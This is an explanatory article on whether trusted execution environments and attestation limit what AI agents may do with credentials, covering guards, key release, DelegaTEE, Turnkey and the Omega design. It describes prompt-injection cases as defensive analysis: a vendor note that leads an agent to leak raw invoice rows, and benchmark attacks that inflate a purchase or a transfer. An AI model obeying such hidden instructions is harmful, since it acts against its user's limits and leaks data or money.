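# Do Secure Enclaves and Trusted Execution Environments Address Authorization Risks in AI Agents?

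## Trusted hardware and agent authorization: the basic ideas

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that protects code and data from the rest of the machine and from its operator. Cloud companies rent out TEEs as "confidential computing", mostly to customers who want to process sensitive data, such as medical or bank records, on servers they do not own. TEEs are now also used for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out through outside services. An agent reads mail, queries databases, edits files and sends messages, using passwords and access tokens that belong to its user or the user's employer.

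Giving an agent such credentials creates two risks. Somebody who controls the server might steal the credentials or tamper with the agent, or the agent, running exactly as installed, might use the credentials for something the user never allowed. Chip makers designed TEEs to address the first risk by protecting a computation from its host. TEEs do not decide what that computation may do to other systems, so they do not keep an agent within its permissions. They may still help indirectly, because the software that does decide what an agent may do also runs on a machine where somebody could tamper with it.

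### What a TEE isolates, and from whom

Companies routinely encrypt data on disk and data crossing a network, but a processor has to decrypt data to compute on it. On an ordinary cloud server, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and the people who administer them can then read it. A TEE prevents this. As the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI explains in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the processor reads encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the workload, the workload operates on the data in isolation, and the processor encrypts the result before writing it back. The hardware holds the key, and no other software on the machine can access it, however privileged.

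The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines a trusted execution environment (TEE) in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as an environment that provides "a level of assurance" of three properties. Data confidentiality means that unauthorized entities cannot view data while the TEE is using it. Data integrity means that they cannot add, remove or alter that data. Code integrity means that they cannot add, remove or alter the code the TEE is executing.

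The consortium's list of unauthorized entities includes other applications on the host, the host operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, service providers, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access to the hardware. It does not include the program inside the TEE or the person who gives that program its instructions. "Integrity" is also a narrow term, since a payroll program with a bug that pays everybody twice keeps its integrity inside a TEE as long as nobody outside has altered the program or its data. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) says that the technology addresses threats external to the workload and does not protect against vulnerabilities within the boundary, whether in the guest operating system, its utilities or the workload itself. ANSSI gives weak passwords and SQL injection as examples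 of faults that a TEE does not fix.

A TEE also does not guarantee that a program will keep running. The infrastructure operator (whoever controls the host machine, its hypervisor and its administration) can always switch the machine off. The TEE's isolation depends on the security of the hardware, which researchers have broken more than once.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares the main platforms with agents in mind. The platforms differ mainly in how much they enclose.

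- Intel SGX protects selected parts of an application in an enclave, which is a TEE that encloses a single program or part of one.
- Intel TDX encloses a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain, and shuts out the hypervisor.
- AMD SEV-SNP also encloses a virtual machine; earlier versions hid its memory and then its processor registers, and in 2021 AMD added integrity protection.
- Arm CCA encloses virtual machines on newer Arm processors, in compartments that Arm calls realms.
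- AWS Nitro Enclaves are small, locked-down virtual machines that a customer splits off from a rented server.
- NVIDIA's confidential GPUs extend a TEE on the main processor to the graphics chips that run AI models.

A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that encloses a whole virtual machine. An existing application can move into one without changes, whereas using SGX in its original style requires a developer to split the application into trusted and untrusted halves. However, the boundary of a confidential virtual machine also contains a complete guest operating system, and a flaw anywhere in that system endangers everything else inside. Agents are large programs with many dependencies, so Forough and colleagues judge the virtual-machine products the better fit for a full agent service. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* explains that in TDX a special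 software module, running in its own processor mode, sits between host and guest, while the processor encrypts the guest's memory and isolates its registers.

Nitro differs from the other designs in which parties it keeps out. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* says that no process, application or user on the parent server, not even its root administrator, can access the data inside an enclave. AWS's own hypervisor enforces this isolation, so an enclave protects customers from their own staff and from malware on their own servers, but they still have to trust AWS. TDX and SEV-SNP are designed so that customers don't have to trust the hypervisor, though they still have to trust the chip maker.

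GPUs gained trusted-hardware protections later than main processors did. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), systems with NVIDIA's H100 generation of GPUs encrypt and authenticate data passing between the main processor and the GPU, but do not encrypt the GPU's own memory or the direct NVLink connections between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that prompts, model weights and generated text therefore stay protected on the processor, on the links and in GPU memory.

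### Remote attestation

Isolation is of little use to a customer who cannot verify that it is in place. A dishonest host could run the customer's program on an ordinary machine, or run a modified copy, and the replies might look the same to the customer. Remote attestation addresses this problem with a hardware-signed statement of what a TEE has loaded, which a remote party can check.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a public program f, which takes a public input x and, optionally, a secret input s, and returns r = f(x, s). The procedure relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Any change to the data changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash.

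1. The host loads f into the TEE, and the TEE records a hash of the program. This hash is the measurement, m.
2. The program runs on x and s and produces r. It then computes a second hash, d = Hash(x, r), which commits it to that particular input and output, and hands d to the TEE's attestation service.
3. The attestation service puts m and d into one document and signs it with a key that the platform protects. A chain of certificates connects this key to a root that the platform's maker publishes (Intel for TDX, AWS for Nitro).
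4. The verifier, who holds x, r, the signed document and the published source of f, makes three checks. The signature and its certificates must be valid. The value of m must match the measurement that the verifier expects, ideally one computed independently from the source. And the hash of x and r must equal d.

The hardware signs whatever value of d the program supplies without checking it, so a dishonest program could supply the hash of an answer it never computed. The verifier can trust d once it knows from m that the program was f and can read in f's source that f computes d from its real input and output. The verifier must therefore use the signature to establish which code ran before it can use that code to assess the answer.

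Jin and colleagues tested the checks against simulated tampering. When they changed a line of the measured code, m no longer matched in all 10 trials. When they changed a random byte of the signed document, the signature failed in all 100 trials, and when they changed the response shown to the user, the hash of x and r failed to match d in all 100 trials. Attestation was quick, taking about 98 milliseconds to generate and about 5 to verify. Generating responses and running safety checks on them took 25% to 38% longer inside the enclave than without a TEE. The enclave also had to hold its entire runtime in memory, which required a larger server at $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary server that could run the same agent.

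Two features of the procedure matter for agents. First, neither hash includes the secret input s. This is deliberate, since it lets a company keep part of its system private while proving the rest, but the verifier has to trust s without checking it. Second, the TEE takes the measurement at launch. ANSSI notes that a workload can add pages of memory after startup, and the report does not reflect their contents. The Confidential Computing Consortium concedes that attestation will not detect it if an attacker exploits a bug in the program after launch.

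Engineers deal with late-loaded code by measuring in layers. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give an example in which code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system kernel before starting it. The kernel can then measure an application. Each measurement is reliable only if the layers before it are sound. In practice the chain often stops before it reaches the applications. Ordinary attestation of a confidential virtual machine may prove which system image it booted but not which applications it runs, so many machines doing quite different work present the same measurement. ANSSI found in October 2025 that no cloud provider let customers audit the full chain for a confidential virtual machine, though customers with enough expertise could build one on bare-metal servers.

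When a system uses a GPU, the verifier needs two pieces of evidence. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a system in which Intel's TDX supplies a signed measurement of the virtual machine and NVIDIA's hardware supplies a separate report on the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of evidence passes validation.

### Releasing keys to attested code

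A signed statement does nothing by itself. Somebody has to act on it, and the usual action is to hand over a secret.

A workload's image is stored unencrypted before it starts, so a host could read any password that a developer had included in it. The password therefore has to be sent after the program is running inside the TEE, and the sender should first check that the recipient is the right program in a real TEE. In attestation-gated key release, a key service gives a program a secret only after checking its attestation.

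AWS's Key Management Service can restrict the use of a key to particular enclaves. The key's owner writes a policy stating which measurements an enclave must present, and according to AWS, the service will not use the key for any enclave whose signed measurements differ. A Nitro enclave has no network connection of its own, so the service's reply passes through the parent server. To keep that server from reading the reply, AWS says, the service encrypts it under a public key included in the enclave's attestation document. The matching private key exists only inside the enclave. Unless the owner adds the measurement conditions, none of this protection applies, and the standard policy gives the owner's AWS account full access to the key, including decryption.

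An operator can encrypt the agent's mail token and have the key service decrypt it only for the version of the agent that the operator has reviewed. Someone who breaks into the parent server finds only the encrypted token. A modified agent has a different measurement, so the key service does not release the token to it. ANSSI stresses that if the cloud provider also runs the key service, the customer still has to trust the provider, and the scheme mainly protects against other tenants and flaws in the infrastructure.

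Key release is, in a sense, a form of authorization. Birkholz and colleagues, writing for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, separate three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party applies its own policy to the verifier's result, for instance to decide on authorization. In one of their examples, a healthcare system refuses to send patient records to a machine not known to be in a good state. This policy concerns the machine and its software. Once the reviewed agent has its mail token, the key service plays no part in deciding which messages the agent sends with it.

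### How an agent acts on other systems

The language model in an agent only produces text, and ordinary software around it, called the runtime, carries out actions such as sending an email. The runtime gives the model a list of tools, each with a description and a format for its arguments. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request containing the tool's name, such as send_email, and arguments such as a recipient and an attachment. The runtime parses the request, adds the credential that the mail service requires, and sends both to the service. The service checks the credential and sends the message. The result comes back as text, which is added to what the model has already read and influences its next request.

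A tool call is any request by an agent that makes an outside system read, write, send or execute something. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) hold that security decisions should be made at each tool call, because that is when the model's written plan takes effect outside the model. The number of tools has grown quickly. They cite a count of 177,436 tools in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

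An operator can put a guard between the model's request and the outside service. The guard, also called a policy enforcement point, allows or refuses the agent's tool calls. It may be in the runtime, in a separate gateway or at the service itself. Most guards make per-action checks, which means they allow or refuse each tool call based only on that call and its arguments.

A TEE can enclose the runtime, the agent's memory, its credentials and the guard. It cannot enclose the mail service, which belongs to somebody else, and it often does not enclose the language model. When Jin and colleagues ran an agent called OpenClaw in a Nitro enclave, every call to the model went to an external provider. An encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave keeps the parent server from reading this traffic. The hardware cannot control what the recipient does with it, so Forough and colleagues treat misuse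 of data that has intentionally left the TEE as outside the TEE's protection.

### Authentication, authorization and delegation

Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorization determines whether a given action is allowed, for whom and for what task. People often conflate the two because, in everyday software, logging in largely settles what a user can do. When an employee signs in to a payroll system, for example, the system looks up the employee's role and enables the features that role allows.

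An agent can be authenticated without being authorized to do what it requests. A valid token shows a mail service that a request comes from a particular agent, or at least from something holding that agent's token, but not that the agent may send this file to this person as part of this task. Surapani and colleagues identify at least four parties that may be distinct in a single tool call: the user who asked for the task, the agent that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. In their view, authorization depends on whose authority the agent is exercising, for what task and within what limits, and having a credential settles little of this.

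An agent gets its authority from a user, who delegates some of their own power to act, and the agent may pass some of it on to a second agent that handles part of the work. In a well-built system, each handover narrows the authority or leaves it the same. Conventional software manages this with tokens that specify the permissions of each service in a chain. But much of what a user delegates to an agent exists only as a sentence in the user's instructions. Forough and colleagues regard this as one of the main differences between agents and earlier cloud software, because every intermediate agent can misread, alter or lose the sentence, and attesting the code at each step does not show that its meaning was preserved.

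Under the long-standing principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent that summarizes calendars, for example, should not be able to delete files, so that no mistake or trick can make it do so. The principle works only where permissions are fine-grained enough to express the intended limit. A token can grant permission to send mail, perhaps only to certain addresses, but no common token has a field for "send the totals but leave out the details".

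### The confused deputy and prompt injection

In 1988, Norm Hardy named a related failure the "confused deputy." His example was a compiler with permission to write to certain system files, including a file of billing records. A user without that permission ran the compiler and named the billing file as the place for its output, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. Nobody broke in, and the compiler used only permissions it had, but it used them on behalf of someone who lacked them.

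AI agents are unusually prone to the confused deputy problem. Hardy's compiler took instructions only from the command line, but a language model receives the user's request, the operator's standing instructions, retrieved documents, emails and the results of earlier tool calls as one stream of text. Nothing in the form of that text reliably separates instructions from information. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that an agent will read and then follow. The attacker needs no password or access to the server, and may only have to send an email.

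Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem, because the agent acts on text from an untrusted source with the user's authority. They suggest keeping two separate records. One traces authority from the user down to the tool, and the other traces where each piece of content came from and where it may go. An email inbox appears in both, because the agent has permission to read it and strangers can leave instructions in it. On their account, a sound authorization decision needs both records, so that the guard can check whether the agent has the power to take an action and whether the content that prompted it came from a source entitled to request it.

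Encryption and attestation do not protect the model from malicious text in a document the agent was supposed to read, because the text arrives through a legitimate channel and the agent's code has not changed. Forough and colleagues compare this with ordinary services, where a developer can require a valid signature on every command. No equivalent check exists for a plain English instruction inside such a document.

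### The invoice example

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices. The result is to go to an outside auditor, with the restriction "summary totals only". The agent is allowed to read the invoices, write files and email the auditor. While working, it reads a vendor's note that contains a hidden instruction. It obeys the instruction and copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then emails that file to the auditor.

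Each tool call is permitted on its own. The agent may read invoices, write files and email the auditor. It read the invoices, wrote a file with an unremarkable name, report.csv, and emailed the auditor at the correct address. A guard that checks each action separately would allow all three, and a stricter application of least privilege would not obviously have helped, since the job needs all three permissions. Yet together the calls broke the user's restriction. Detecting the breach requires connecting the attachment to the rows it came from, and both to a phrase the user typed at the start.

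A trace is the ordered record of an agent's actions in one run. A compositional authorization failure occurs when every action in a trace is permissible but the trace as a whole breaks the user's policy. The failure can also span two runs, if one prepares a file and the next sends it. Hossain and colleagues call such violations "cumulative" and contrast them with local ones, which are visible in a single call. If the vendor's note had told the agent to mail the rows to a stranger, the violation would have been local, because the address alone would have revealed it.

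The attacker sends the data to an honest auditor, who is presumably not working with the vendor. This makes the example more useful, because nothing about the recipient is suspicious and the only thing left to detect is the broken restriction. An agent could produce exactly the same trace without an attacker if it misunderstood "summary totals only" or lost track of the phrase halfway through a long task.

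Now suppose the operator runs the entire agent in a confidential virtual machine. The host cannot read the invoices in memory. The attestation verifies and the measurement matches the reviewed version of the agent, so the key service releases the mail token to the agent. The agent still reads the vendor's note, writes report.csv and sends it, even though all of the hardware's guarantees have held. Forough and colleagues write that memory isolation does not by itself stop a prompt-injected agent from leaking data through its outputs or tool calls.

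### Compute-layer and authorization-layer controls

Compute-layer controls govern where code runs and in what state. They include memory encryption, remote attestation and attestation-gated key release. These controls address stolen memory images, altered copies of the agent and secrets sent to the wrong machine.

Authorization-layer controls govern what an agent's code may do to other systems. Examples include narrowly scoped tokens, guards on tool calls, requests for the user's approval before a message goes out, and lineage tracking, which records the data each file or message was made from. These controls address actions that involve the wrong recipient or the wrong file, and some also try to address harmful combinations of individually harmless steps.

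The boundary between compute-layer and authorization-layer controls is not always clear. Key release grants access, but it counts as a compute-layer control because it depends on a measurement of code, even when the secret it releases is a mail token. A guard inside an enclave uses both layers. Its rules about tool calls are authorization-layer controls, and the enclave that keeps the infrastructure operator from rewriting them is a compute-layer control. If the rules don't cover raw invoice rows, running the guard in an enclave doesn't fill that gap.

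## The case that trusted hardware makes agent authorization stronger

On an ordinary server, the infrastructure operator can change or remove the software that enforces limits on what an agent may do. People who favor running agents in TEEs therefore argue that this software needs protection from its host, as do the credentials it controls and the records it keeps. Few of them think that a TEE can itself decide whether a particular email should go out. In the Confidential Computing Consortium's account of a 2026 industry summit, the consortium's executive director, Mike Bursell, argues that a hardware boundary has to be "the floor beneath everything built on top".

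Many of the people who make this case have a commercial interest in it. The consortium exists to speed up the adoption of TEEs, and its members include chip makers and cloud providers. OPAQUE and Anjuna, both discussed below, sell software for running and governing agents inside TEEs. The most detailed version of the argument, however, comes from academics in Munich and Lisbon. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Omega that combines nearly everything the other advocates ask for.

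### Protecting the guard from its host

Bursell (2026), in *Protecting Agentic AI Workloads with Confidential Computing*, compares a company's chief financial officer with its system administrators. The administrators have no authority to approve payments, but on standard machines, he writes, whoever controls the infrastructure controls everything that runs on it. If the financial officer has an agent, the administrators can read the agent's private key and use every power the officer delegated to it. They can also change the agent's identity or instructions.

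Likewise, an administrator who can edit a guard's rules, or stop the guard and send requests in its place, effectively holds every permission the guard can grant. The company has formally given the financial officer and the administrators different powers, but the administrators can use the officer's whenever they like.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported an expert panel's work to the US Air Force, gave computer security a standard for components like guards. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defenses mostly kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about a malicious user who was authorized to log in and could write programs to get at other people's data.

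The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program that acts, a column for each thing it might act on, and entries such as "read" or "write". For an agent, the row would be the agent acting for a particular user, and the columns would be mailboxes, files and payment services. A guard on tool calls is an attempt to build a reference monitor for agents.

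Anderson set three requirements:

1. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter it can get around it.
2. The system must always invoke it. If some programs skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody knows whether it works.

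Anderson used GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, to show how a product could fail all of these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program within its own memory. But the operating system mostly ran with that check suspended when it did work for a program, such as reading a file, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself counted as the mechanism, its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze, and testers had broken into it several times.

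A TEE meets most of the first requirement. The host cannot alter the guard's code or rules in memory, and if somebody replaces them before launch, the measurement changes. But this protects the guard only against threats from outside the TEE. If the agent and the guard share a TEE, and a bug lets the agent overwrite the guard's rules, memory encryption won't prevent it. The designer needs another barrier between the two.

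The hardware helps only indirectly with the second requirement. A guard in an enclave checks only the calls that reach it, so an agent that runs elsewhere with its own copy of the mail token can call the mail service directly. Designers can prevent this by giving the token only to the guard, so that the agent can send mail only through the guard. The enclave then stops administrators from copying the token out of the guard's memory.

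Trusted hardware does not help with the third requirement, so developers still have to write a guard small enough for people to verify. The hardware measures a large program as readily as a small one, and the guest operating system in a confidential virtual machine is probably much larger than the system Anderson thought too big to analyze.

Anderson's panel also assumed that the system had correctly identified its users, that somebody had physically secured the machine and its communications, and that the hardware worked. The reference monitor enforces a list that an outside authority has already drawn up. The military could base that list on its system of clearances, but an agent's user has often typed only one sentence.

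Two companies announced products based on this argument in June 2026. Anjuna (2026) introduced Overwatch, a control layer that runs inside an attested TEE and applies policies to an agent's use of tools and data. Anjuna's chief executive says customers need to know whether they can trust the control layer as well as the agent. OPAQUE (2026) announced Confidential MCP, a version of the Model Context Protocol that, according to the company, enforces policies in hardware and produces evidence of every tool call.

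Both companies slightly overstate what their products do. Anjuna calls its control layer "incorruptible", but no TEE can guarantee that for software that might have bugs. OPAQUE says "in hardware", but its design implies that software evaluates the policy while the hardware keeps the host from interfering, which is still useful. Neither announcement includes test results, and Anjuna was still looking for companies to give early feedback.

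### Giving credentials only to reviewed code

Attestation-gated key release keeps a credential away from a modified agent. Advocates of TEEs also want to use it to ensure that a guard is in place. An operator could build the agent, the guard and the guard's rules into one image, so that a single measurement covers all three. If an administrator then loosened a rule or removed the guard, the measurement would change and the agent would not receive the credential it needs to log in.

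Khandavilli (2026), a product manager for confidential computing at Microsoft, calls for something like this under the name "measured policy-as-code". His example is an agent that approves payments and might use OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account through tokens. A service that receives an OAuth token can tell which permissions it carries, but not what code is using it or what policy governs that code. He writes that OAuth "handles authorization, not runtime integrity". His slides say that current agent-security products from companies such as Okta, Cequence and BeyondTrust base trust only on software. He lists measured policy as one of four gaps, along with hardware-rooted identities for agents, evidence that works across different systems, and a way for clouds to accept each other's evidence. He says some of these still need work from the wider industry.

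The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035* also recommends to NIST, the US standards body, that agents stop using static API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software. A copied API key works for anybody until its owner notices and revokes it. The consortium proposes that agents instead use identities that last for seconds or minutes, obtained through attestation of their code and platform. A thief could use a stolen identity only briefly, and could get another only by passing attestation with the approved code. Services called key brokers would also require attestation before releasing other credentials.

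The consortium expects the incentive to steal keys to grow as agents begin paying for services. It wants any agent that can make financial transactions to keep its keys in a TEE or a certified hardware security module, a specialized device for storing and using keys.

Companies can already get some of this. In *Agentic AI Security is moving fast. Here's where to start*, Martinez recommends confidential containers, which run groups of containers inside hardware-isolated virtual machines and give them secrets only after attestation. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes using the same approach to release the keys that decrypt AI models.

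The consortium wants agents that work together to attest to one another, in a scheme it calls "Agentic Zero Trust". Two agents would connect through attested TLS, a version of the usual encrypted web connection that also carries attestation evidence. Each would learn the other's identity and what code it is running, and policies would set out what each agent can do. The consortium lists authorization separately from identity and measurement.

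The paper is less careful about confused deputy attacks between agents, which it attributes to a lack of authentication protocols that include attestation. Attestation would help if someone had replaced an agent with a rogue copy, but the compiler in Hardy's original confused deputy example was genuine and would have passed attestation.

The consortium also wants tool servers to run in TEEs, so that an attacker cannot substitute a fake server or alter the tools on a real one. It admits that a server may run software that was not measured. Some package managers accept unsigned packages for tool servers, and a server that installs packages when it starts could install unreviewed code. The consortium also warns that some existing attested TLS protocols are open to attacks that replay evidence or relay it from another machine, and that TEEs do not protect against all physical attacks.

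Many monitoring tools inspect a program's memory from outside. A TEE blocks that inspection by attackers and by the company's own security team, so an operator who moves an agent into a TEE might lose one way of noticing that it is misbehaving. The consortium acknowledges this limitation and says that operators will need different monitoring mechanisms.

### Keys that sign only what a policy allows

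An agent that receives a token can misuse it. A stricter design keeps the credential in an enclave that the agent cannot enter. The enclave checks each request against a policy before using the credential on the agent's behalf. A prompt injection may then control everything the agent asks for, but it cannot reveal the credential or bypass the policy. This seems to be the advocates' strongest argument, because the agent has to go through the enclave to act.

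The idea is older than today's agents. Matetic, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *DelegaTEE*, used Intel SGX to let one person share an online account with another without sharing the password. They called this "brokered delegation". In the version that runs without a central service, it works like this:

1. The account's owner and the person receiving access (the delegatee) agree on a shared secret.
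2. The delegatee starts an enclave on her own computer and enters the secret.
3. The owner connects to the enclave, checks its attestation and uses the secret to confirm that it is the delegatee's.
4. The owner sends the enclave the password and a policy.
5. The delegatee sends her requests to the enclave, which logs in to the service and forwards only those the policy allows.

The enclave in this design runs on the computer of the person it restricts. Matetic and colleagues argue that no alternative would work unless the service itself supported delegation. The owner could stay online and relay every request, but this is impractical. The owner could also give the delegatee a program with the password hidden inside, but cryptographers have proved that no general method can hide secrets in programs in the way this would require.

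In one example, a conference organizer wants an assistant to answer questions from attendees. The policy lets the assistant read and reply only to messages that match a search for the conference's name. The assistant cannot delete anything or write to other addresses, and the organizer can limit how many messages it sends in a given period. For payments, the policy can restrict the merchants, the size of each purchase and the total spent. An account owner could give the same instructions to an AI agent today, and would have the same reasons not to hand over the password.

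DelegaTEE's enclaves were also fairly small. Each consisted of 1,900 to 4,000 lines of the system's own code and a 51,000-line encryption library. This comes closer to Anderson's third requirement than a whole virtual machine does.

Matetic and colleagues write that the enclave guarantees that the delegatee stays within the policy, but "the burden remains on the Owner" to choose a suitable one. They note that someone could combine allowed actions to reach a forbidden result. Each service also needs its own policy code, which someone has to update when the service changes. They suggest a kind of app store where experts would review policies written by others.

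Brokered delegation can also undermine authorization. For example, a subscriber could sell limited access to a streaming account against the streaming company's rules, and the enclave would enforce the subscriber's terms because the subscriber supplied the policy.

The clearest current use of this design is in digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, where a transaction needs a signature from a private key and anybody who gets the key can take the money, usually for good. AWS describes one such system, Turnkey, in an article by one of its solutions architects and Turnkey's chief technology officer, so both companies have a stake in the system. They report that Turnkey has been in production for almost four years and protects millions of wallets and keys, including some that AI agents use.

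Turnkey divides the work of authorizing and signing a transaction among several AWS Nitro enclaves. When an agent asks to send money, one enclave reads the unsigned transaction and extracts details for the policy check. A second authenticates the request and evaluates it against the customer's policy, which might restrict the asset, the recipient or the amount. The decision goes to a third enclave, the signer, which verifies that it came from the policy enclave. If it did, the signer decrypts the wallet's secret, derives the key, signs the transaction and discards the key. Software on the host machine cannot impersonate the policy enclave, because it lacks the key that enclave uses to sign its decisions.

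Turnkey also prevents any one of its own engineers from quietly installing a more lenient policy engine. An enclave can start work only after several operators have each supplied a share of a master secret. Before supplying a share, each operator independently builds the software from source and checks that the build's measurement matches the one in the enclave's attestation.

According to the article, even a fully compromised agent "cannot exfiltrate funds outside the policy envelope", but an attacker can still misuse funds within it. If the policy allows payments of up to $500 to any supplier, an attacker who controls the agent can send $500 to the wrong supplier. The customer still has a firm limit on the loss, which does not depend on how the language model behaves.

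Digital assets suit this design unusually well. No asset can move without a signature, so every transaction must go through the enclave that holds the only key, which meets Anderson's second requirement almost automatically. A transaction also lists the asset, amount and destination in a fixed format that a policy can check. An email to an auditor has an address in a fixed format, but the content that the policy needs to check may be in an attachment.

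Other companies use variations of this design. In MetaMask's architecture for server wallets, the agent holds a key that only proves its identity, while the enclave applies the policy and holds a separate key that controls the funds. Cubist's *Introducing programmable key management policies* describes policies that are ordinary programs running inside a TEE, with proof of which program is in force. Catena, which lets businesses run agents that handle money, used to check an agent's policy only in its own application. It now also uses Turnkey to check the policy when signing, where the application cannot interfere.

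An enclave protects less if it holds the key but not the policy. Coinbase's *Security* page lists checking the signature on each request, generating keys and signing transactions among its enclave's tasks, but not checking policy. In such a design, nobody can extract the key, but keeping signatures within the user's limits depends on checks made outside the enclave.

### Records that outsiders can check

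An agent's operator may need to show a customer or regulator which rules applied to a transaction. Ordinary logs are weak evidence because the operator usually controls the machine that stores them. An enclave can sign each record with a key the operator does not have, and attestation links that key to the code that made the record.

In DelegaTEE's design, the enclave signs a timestamped record of every request and response, in case the owner and the delegatee later disagree about who did what. The signature stops the host from forging entries, but the host could still delete some. Matetic and colleagues suggest numbering the entries with a hardware counter that can only go up, so that a deleted entry would leave a gap. The enclave could also wait for a receipt from an independent backup service before continuing.

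Turnkey produces a signed statement for each policy decision. The statement contains the outcome, such as "allow", and hashes of the data the policy engine used. Anyone with the same data can confirm that the engine evaluated this request under this customer's configuration. OPAQUE promises similar "receipts" for every action an agent takes. In August 2026 it announced TRACE, an open format for recording what software ran, which policies governed it, what kinds of data it handled and which tools it used. OPAQUE developed the format with several chip and infrastructure firms and contributed it to the Linux Foundation, so that customers would not end up with incompatible records from different vendors.

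These records help authorization mostly after an agent has acted. A company has a reason to leave a guard on if it knows an auditor can detect that the guard was disabled, and a customer can refuse to deal with an agent that has no such record. Relying on the records requires trusting the attested code that writes them, and they show which policy the guard applied, but not whether it was the right one.

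### Omega: a complete design

Bodea and colleagues built Omega for companies that run many agents on rented servers. In their example, one agent analyzes confidential employee and transaction records for compliance problems and another finds supporting documents. The agents depend on a model from one company, tools from several others and a cloud provider that hosts everything. Each agent could run in its own confidential virtual machine, but the researchers found that such a machine takes about 18 seconds to boot, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 of them on a server. This setup also provides no supervision of what the agent does.

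Omega puts all the agents into one confidential virtual machine and divides that machine internally. AMD's SEV-SNP has a feature for this, called virtual machine privilege levels, in which the processor records which level may access each page of memory. Omega uses three:

- Level 0, the most privileged, contains a small trusted monitor. It records measurements as the system starts and sets the memory permissions for the other levels.
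- Level 1 contains the software that runs the agents, including the storage system, the connection to the GPU and the guard.
- Level 2 contains the agents and the language model, each in its own sandbox.

The outer boundary keeps the cloud provider out, and the inner boundaries keep an agent away from the guard. An agent at level 2 has no direct access to the network or storage, so it must go through level 1 to use a tool. In this design, the hardware supports Anderson's first two requirements against both the agent and the host. The third is more doubtful because, although the monitor is small, the prototype's level 1 includes Linux and a guard managed by Python code.

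#### Attesting an agent's parts

A user of Omega wants to know which model, agent and policy produced an answer, but measuring all of them every time would be slow. In tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega therefore uses what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation, which takes a single measurement of each part that rarely changes and reuses the result.

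The processor measures the trusted monitor before the machine starts. The monitor then measures the software that loads after it and stops the boot if a measurement is wrong. Level 1 checks the GPU's attestation. When a user first connects, Omega returns a signed report covering all this and a public key for setting up an encrypted channel between them. For each later task, Omega measures only the user's input, the user's policy and the result, which takes about 200 milliseconds. It combines these measurements with the stored ones of the agent, the model and the agent provider's policy. The user also sends a fresh random number with each request, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

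Bodea and colleagues checked this protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols. They proved that if a user accepts the report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result with the requested configuration, even when an attacker controls the network. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works.

#### What the policies can express

When an agent requests a tool, the guard extracts the relevant fields from the request and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows the call, Omega forwards it. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message. The guard uses Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source policy engine, and runs where the agent can neither change it nor read its rules.

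A policy can name the permitted servers, tools and other agents. It can compare a tool's arguments with a list or a text pattern, for instance to permit only certain files or recipients. It can also require the user's approval before a call. Every condition in the published language concerns the current call except numCalls, which counts how many times the agent has called a given function, so that a policy can limit an agent to one purchase.

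A count retains very little information about earlier calls. In the invoice example, an Omega policy could allow the agent to send only one email to the auditor and could search the message text for anything that looks like an invoice row. But it could not prohibit sending a file made from the raw invoices, because no condition in the language refers to the data an earlier call read or to where a file's contents came from. The operator could ask the user to approve every email, but the user would then have to open report.csv and notice the problem.

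Omega does record the earlier calls. Its log includes each agent's launch, tasks, model requests, tool calls and policy decisions, and later changes to the log are detectable. Omega returns the relevant part of the log with the result, so the user can check it immediately. An investigator could probably reconstruct much of the invoice leak from the log, but the guard doesn't use it that way when deciding whether to send the email.

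#### How well the guard worked

Bodea and colleagues tested the guard with an adapted version of MCPSecBench, a collection of attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol. They wrote their own attacks and simulated tools, tried five kinds of attack with 20 user prompts each, and averaged the results over 10 runs. In one attack, the user asks to buy a guitar and a hidden instruction states that guitars always come in pairs. In another, the user asks to transfer $125 and a hidden instruction adds $1,000 to the amount.

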